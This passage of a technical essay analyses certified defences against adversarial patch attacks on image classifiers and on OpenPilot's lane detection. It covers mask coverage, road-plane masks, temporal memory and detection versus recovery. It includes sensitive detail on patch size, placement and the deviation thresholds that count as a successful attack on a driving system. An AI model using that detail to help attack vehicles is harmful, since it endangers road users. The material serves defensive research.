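A defence can allow for many patch shapes by using several sets of masks. Xiang and colleagues proved that PatchCleanser needs only six mask shapes to cover every rectangular patch that takes up at most 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, from thin horizontal strips to thin vertical ones. For example, a patch 8 pixels high can be at most 62 pixels wide, so it fits under a mask 12 pixels high and 83 wide.

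The next table shows how unknown patch shapes and second patches affect certified classifiers on ImageNet. The PatchCleanser results come from 500 images, and the HiCert results, from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, come from 5,000.

| Attack | PatchCleanser (recovery), certified | HiCert (detection), certified | HiCert, false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
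| One 1% square | 68.2% | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| Any 1% rectangle | 49.8% | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares, 1% in total | – | 80.2% | 61.2% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | – | – |
| Two squares, 2% in total | 45.8% | – | – |

Recovery falls by 18 percentage points when the defence doesn't know the patch's shape, and by 17 when a 2% patch is split into two squares, although the attacker controls the same number of pixels. Detection falls by less than two points in either case, but only because HiCert raises more false alerts. When defending against two squares, it raises an alert on three in five of the clean images that its network recognises correctly, so a driver would soon ignore the warnings.

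Neither test used more than two patches, so they provide little evidence about eight. Losses also depend on the images. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, PatchCleanser still certified 91.8% of images against any 1% rectangle and 89.2% against two 1% squares.

Zhou and colleagues show that allowing for a second patch does not help PatchCleanser certify frames in which one patch has already fooled the undefended network. Their method, MRCert, issues no certificate when its tests indicate two or more patches, but it still tries to restore the right label.

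Some defences need less advance information about the patch. Chiang and colleagues found that the robustness of their certified defence carried over surprisingly well to patch shapes it wasn't designed for. They also obtained preliminary certificates against attacks on scattered pixels. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network trained for patches of varying size, proportions and position. The paper reports certified robustness to patches of 5 by 5 pixels for 60% of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

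If the patch's size is unknown, the safest option is to overestimate it. Designing PatchCleanser for a patch four times as large as the actual one, which covered 2% of the image, lowered the share of ImageNet images it certified from 62% to 46% but barely changed its accuracy on clean images.

Estimating the size from the image is riskier. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) estimates the patch's size and passes it to an existing certified defence. If the estimate is too small, that defence's proof no longer applies.

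*Segment and Complete* (2021) starts with a rough outline of the suspected patch and hides every square of a plausible size that roughly matches it. This covers the patch only if the outline is accurate enough, so the method can't guarantee protection against every possible patch.

*ObjectSeeker* masks the image without estimating the patch's size or shape. It divides the image along a horizontal or vertical line, hides one side and runs the object detector on the other, then repeats this for many lines. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side free of it.

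This suits small objects better than lanes. With the dirty road patch 7 metres away, every vertical line through the crop crosses the patch. A horizontal line above the patch leaves only the road beyond 43 metres, and one below it only the stretch from 5.3 to 7 metres. If the three stickers lie to the right, a vertical line beside them leaves two-thirds of the crop. That part includes the left lane line but, in a 3.6-metre lane, includes the right line only beyond 19 metres.

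## Could road-plane masks, another crop or earlier frames close the gap?

Masks drawn on the road surface would help most against long, thin markings and least against a dirty road patch just in front of the car, but no published certified defence appears to use them. A wider view makes the patch fill a smaller share of the image, but this alone doesn't weaken the attack. The patch is smaller in earlier frames, but no frame shows the road without it.

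### Masks measured in metres

A defence could define its masks as rectangles of road in the bird's-eye view, where a marking is the same size at any distance, and use the homography to find their corners in the camera image. Each rectangle becomes a trapezoid in the camera image, large near the car and small far away. If the camera's angle to the road doesn't change, the trapezoids stay the same in every frame.

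The proof behind PatchCleanser does not depend on the shape of the masks. Xiang and colleagues require only a property they call R-covering, where R is the set of all regions the attacker may choose. As in the patch threat model, a region r equals 0 at the pixels inside it and 1 elsewhere, and so does a mask m. The masks are R-covering if every r in R has a mask m with

m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] for every pixel (i, j),

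which means that one mask contains all the attacker's pixels. R can consist of the footprints of every possible 5.4 by 36 metre rectangle of road just as well as of squares 50 pixels wide. Certified detection by Yatsura and colleagues relies on the same property.

If the defence protects a stretch of road 20 metres wide and 60 metres long, starting at the nearest road in the model crop, the dirty road patch covers 194 square metres, or 16% of the stretch. By the same rule as for masks in pixels, six masks across the road and six along it must each measure 7.8 by 40 metres to cover every position of the patch, so each hides 26% of the stretch. A patch that the car has begun to drive over needs no extra masks, because the nearest ones cover whatever remains in view. The last row of masks can continue to the horizon to cover patches that start farther away.

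A mask that runs from 25 metres to the horizon hides at most 4.7% of the crop, but one that starts at the bottom of the crop, in the middle of the lane, hides 63%. The patch itself fills up to 58% of the crop there, and an upright rectangle around it fills up to 71%, so road-plane masks hide only slightly less than upright ones where the patch appears largest. PatchCleanser would also have to test pairs of masks, and two neighbouring masks can hide about 70% of the crop, including all the visible road from 5 to 27 metres ahead.

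Recovery by voting is even harder, because Demasked Smoothing needs at least five strips, each as wide as the patch. Strips along the lane would require a road 27 metres wide, and strips across it would require a stretch 180 metres long.

Road-plane masks help much more with the 36-metre white line, whose enclosing rectangle fills 17% of the crop at 7 metres. A road-plane mask half a metre wide and 40 metres long hides at most 6.7% of the crop. Covering the whole stretch takes 300 such masks, which work only for lines parallel to the lane, so lines that slant across it need additional, slanted masks.

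Road-plane masks would also suit the newer OpenPilot networks, which receive two consecutive frames. If the software knows how far the car moved between frames, it can hide the same piece of road in both.

### Allowing for a road that is not flat

*Towards Inverse Sensor Mapping in Agriculture* warns that even slight deviations in a camera's angle and height cause large errors in the bird's-eye view. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) describes a lane-analysis program whose fixed mapping temporarily makes the width of lane markings uneven on slopes and bumps. The program's lane model compensates for this distortion, but a certificate does not tolerate it.

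Gentle braking pitches the camera by about half a degree, which moves the road by 8 pixel rows in the image. To allow for this in both directions, the mask from 25 metres to the horizon would have to grow from 4.7% to 8.1% of the crop. The masks nearest the car would grow by only about three percentage points, since they already run off the image's bottom edge.

A change of slope is harder to cover. If the road starts to rise at 2° from 20 metres ahead, everything on it beyond 55 metres appears above the horizon row of a flat road, so masks drawn for a flat road can't reach it. The defence would have to extend its masks upwards or measure the slope.

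The masks must allow for the patch's direction too. If the patch lies at an angle of 2° to the masks, its far end is 1.3 metres farther to one side, so the masks must be that much wider. The guarantee would hold only while pitch, slope and direction stay within the assumed limits, and it would not cover patches on signs or other cars.

### Masking before resampling

Software that produces a bird's-eye image usually blends neighbouring camera pixels, so masks applied afterwards can leave traces of the patch just outside their edges. At 40 metres, one camera row covers 1.4 metres of road, and blending two rows can spread the patch's influence that far. The software should therefore mask the camera image before converting it. OpenPilot already resamples the image when it aligns the crop, so masks applied to the crop need a margin of at least one pixel.

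This order matters more when a network sharpens the bird's-eye view. In *The Right (Angled) Perspective*, Bruls, Porav and colleagues (2018) trained one to reduce the blurring and stretching of distant road. A pixel that such a network generates may depend on much of the camera image, so a patch could influence it from far outside the mask.

A lane-detection system can avoid resampling the image. The small robot car in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) runs its lane network on the camera view and converts only the detected lane points to the bird's-eye view. This design is meant to save computation and keep the distant road visible to the network, but it would also work well with road-plane masks.

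### What a wider view changes

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving network from comma.ai that receives images from a wide and a narrow camera. The table gives calculated values for the dirty road patch at 7 metres. Its last column shows how far ahead the far line of a neighbouring lane, which the patch does not cover, first comes into view.

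| Network input | Total pixels | Pixels in the patch | Share of the input | Neighbouring lane's far line visible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model crop | 131,072 | 50,100 | 38% | 19 m |
| Wide model input | 131,072 | 13,500 | 10% | 10 m |
| Both model inputs | 262,144 | 63,600 | 24% | 10 m |
| Full frame | 1,017,336 | 54,200 | 5.3% | 8 m |
| Full frame shrunk to 512 by 384 | 196,608 | 10,500 | 5.3% | 8 m |
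| Model crop without road nearer than 15 m | 62,464 | 10,600 | 17% | 19 m |

Adding the wide input to the crop lowers the patch's share of the input pixels from 38% to 24%, but it also gives the attacker 27% more pixels. Using the full frame lowers the share much further, but it doesn't reduce the number of pixels in the patch either.

Shrinking the full frame reduces that number, but it removes the same proportion of pixels from the lane lines. A 10-centimetre-wide line 20 metres away shrinks from 4.6 pixels to 2.0, and the patch still covers the same 36 metres of lane.

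The gain is real if the added part of the image helps the network locate the lane when a mask hides the patch. On a highway, the full frame shows the neighbouring lane's far line from 8 metres onwards, and a network could use that line to locate the car's own lane. The sky and bonnet add pixels but don't help with this. On a narrow road without other markings, the only useful addition might be the kerb.

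To settle this, researchers would have to train a network on the wider view and measure how often its lane output stays within an accepted error under every mask. Nobody appears to have done so, and a certified score from a test on ordinary photographs is not a substitute.

Cropping out the nearest road reduces the number of pixels an attacker can control. If the crop starts at 15 metres, the patch fills at most about 11,100 pixels, compared with 75,500 in the present crop. But the network then loses the part of the lane that matters most for steering and would have to rely on earlier frames for it.

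### Driving on memory

About a second before a car at highway speed comes within 7 metres of the patch, the patch fills only 1% of the crop. A car that stored the lane's position from that moment and tracked its own movement could, in principle, ignore the newer frames.

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried using outputs from earlier frames to defend against the dirty road patch. They found that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch. Their system stores the outputs for the last seven frames. When confidence drops too far, it brakes, uses the most confident of these outputs and steers within cautious estimates of the lane's edges.

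In the simulator, the original OpenPilot strayed 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, and the modified one only 0.1 to 0.4 metres. In a test on recorded highway images, the full method reduced the deviation by about 67%, partly because of the stored outputs. These are the most encouraging results for any defence against this attack, but the method offers no guarantee. Jiao and colleagues report no test with a patch designed to keep the network's confidence high, and such a patch might defeat the method.

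*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares an object detector's output with its output half a second earlier, which the method assumes to be clean, and searches for a patch if the difference is large. The method flagged 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% of those with smaller ones. The test patches appeared suddenly mid-video, whereas a road patch grows gradually from the horizon and may change the output more slowly.

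The network that Goff and colleagues describe uses image features from the last two seconds. For a dirty road patch that is now 7 metres away, the next table gives the calculated distance and size at the start of each memory period.

| Method | Length of memory | At 20 m/s | At 29 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 0.35 s | 14 m, 9.8% of the crop | 17 m, 6.3% |
| Mu | 0.5 s | 17 m, 6.5% | 22 m, 3.9% |
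| Goff and colleagues | 2 s | 47 m, 0.6% | 65 m, 0.3% |

Only the two-second memory includes frames in which the patch filled less than 1% of the crop. Those frames make up less than half of that memory at highway speed, and the network also receives the newer frames, in which the patch is large. A certificate would have to cover the patch in all the frames at once. *CertMask* lists certified defences for video as future work.

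The way a system combines frames also affects how accurate it is when images are noisy. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESBev* by giving noisy images to a network that finds vehicles in a bird's-eye view. Its intersection over union was 15.5% with the current frame alone, 22.3% when it merged current and past information, and 30.1% when it predicted the present from past frames and the car's movement. The prediction scored highest because noise in the current frame could not affect it. The tests covered faint pixel changes, bad weather and camera faults, but not patches.

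*AD²* (2026) proposes a trained detector that looks for inconsistencies between consecutive frames and between overlapping cameras. This kind of check is unlikely to expose a printed patch, because the patch moves exactly as the road does and appears in the right place in every camera. Even if the detected lane changes abruptly, the images remain consistent.

### What memory has to assume

To use an earlier frame, the car must estimate how it has moved since that frame was taken. Goff and colleagues report an average error of 0.0021 radians per second for a network that estimates turning rate from video. Suppose a car relies on an earlier frame from 39 metres before the patch until the patch's far edge, a distance of 75 metres. If the error always has the same sign, the car drifts by 0.20 metres at 29 m/s and by 0.30 metres at 20 m/s. The drift at 29 m/s is well below the 0.735 metres that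 counted as a successful attack on highways, but the drift at 20 m/s slightly exceeds the 0.285 metres for local roads.

A bigger problem is that the patch lies on the lane in the earlier frames too. A defence that hides the patch in those frames can locate the lane up to the patch but must extrapolate it over the next 36 metres. If it assumes a straight road but a bend with a radius of 880 metres starts at the patch, the estimate is off by 0.735 metres at the far edge. The lane lines beyond the patch would help, but seen from 39 metres before the patch, they are only about one pixel wide.

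Only a record from before the attack shows the road without the patch, and a detailed map could provide one. Sato and colleagues consider maps more feasible for ordinary cars than laser scanners, which then typically cost at least $4,000 each. But if the car misjudges its position, the map won't match the camera image even without an attack.

### Why recovery needs the hidden lane and detection does not

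On a highway, a mask that hides the dirty road patch also removes both lane lines for 36 metres, including the correct copies that Sato and colleagues drew on it. Training can teach a network to make better use of what remains, but it cannot restore information missing from the image. When Saxena and colleagues trained on masked traffic signs, accuracy on signs with actual adversarial patches rose from 73–75% to 81–86%.

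Two roads, A and B, could look identical except inside one rectangle of 5.4 by 36 metres, where their lanes follow different paths. Under the patch threat model, an attacker can make the rectangle on road A look exactly like the one on road B. The camera image is then the same on both roads, so no defence that uses only this image, with or without masks, can recover the correct lane on both.

Real lanes are usually predictable over 36 metres. If both ends of the hidden stretch are visible and the road curves with a radius of 500 metres, a straight line between them is off by at most 0.32 metres. Recovery could therefore work where the network predicts the hidden lane correctly. Predicting it becomes harder once the car reaches the patch, because the near end of the hidden stretch is then out of view.

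A detection defence can also raise an alert. In the example, it can do so whenever it receives the image of road B. This protects road A but causes a false alert on the real road B. When there is no alert, the car steers by the ordinary, unmasked image and keeps all the lane lines.

Detection still needs a rough estimate of the lane from each masked image. Suppose it raises an alert whenever any masked estimate differs by more than δ metres from the lane estimated without a mask. The mask that hides the patch gives the same estimate for the clean and attacked frames. If neither frame raises an alert, both unmasked lanes lie within δ of that estimate, so the attacker can have moved the lane by at most 2δ. To keep this below 0.735 metres, δ must be less than 0.37 metres, and the network must be at least that accurate under every mask to avoid false alerts on a clean road.

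Even this would not be enough for the driving network that Goff and colleagues describe. It steers by its output for the desired curvature of the car's path, and its lane-line outputs are only for display, so a certificate would have to limit changes in the desired curvature. The network might rely less on lane lines than older versions did, for example by following kerbs or barriers, but nobody appears to have tested it with both lines hidden.
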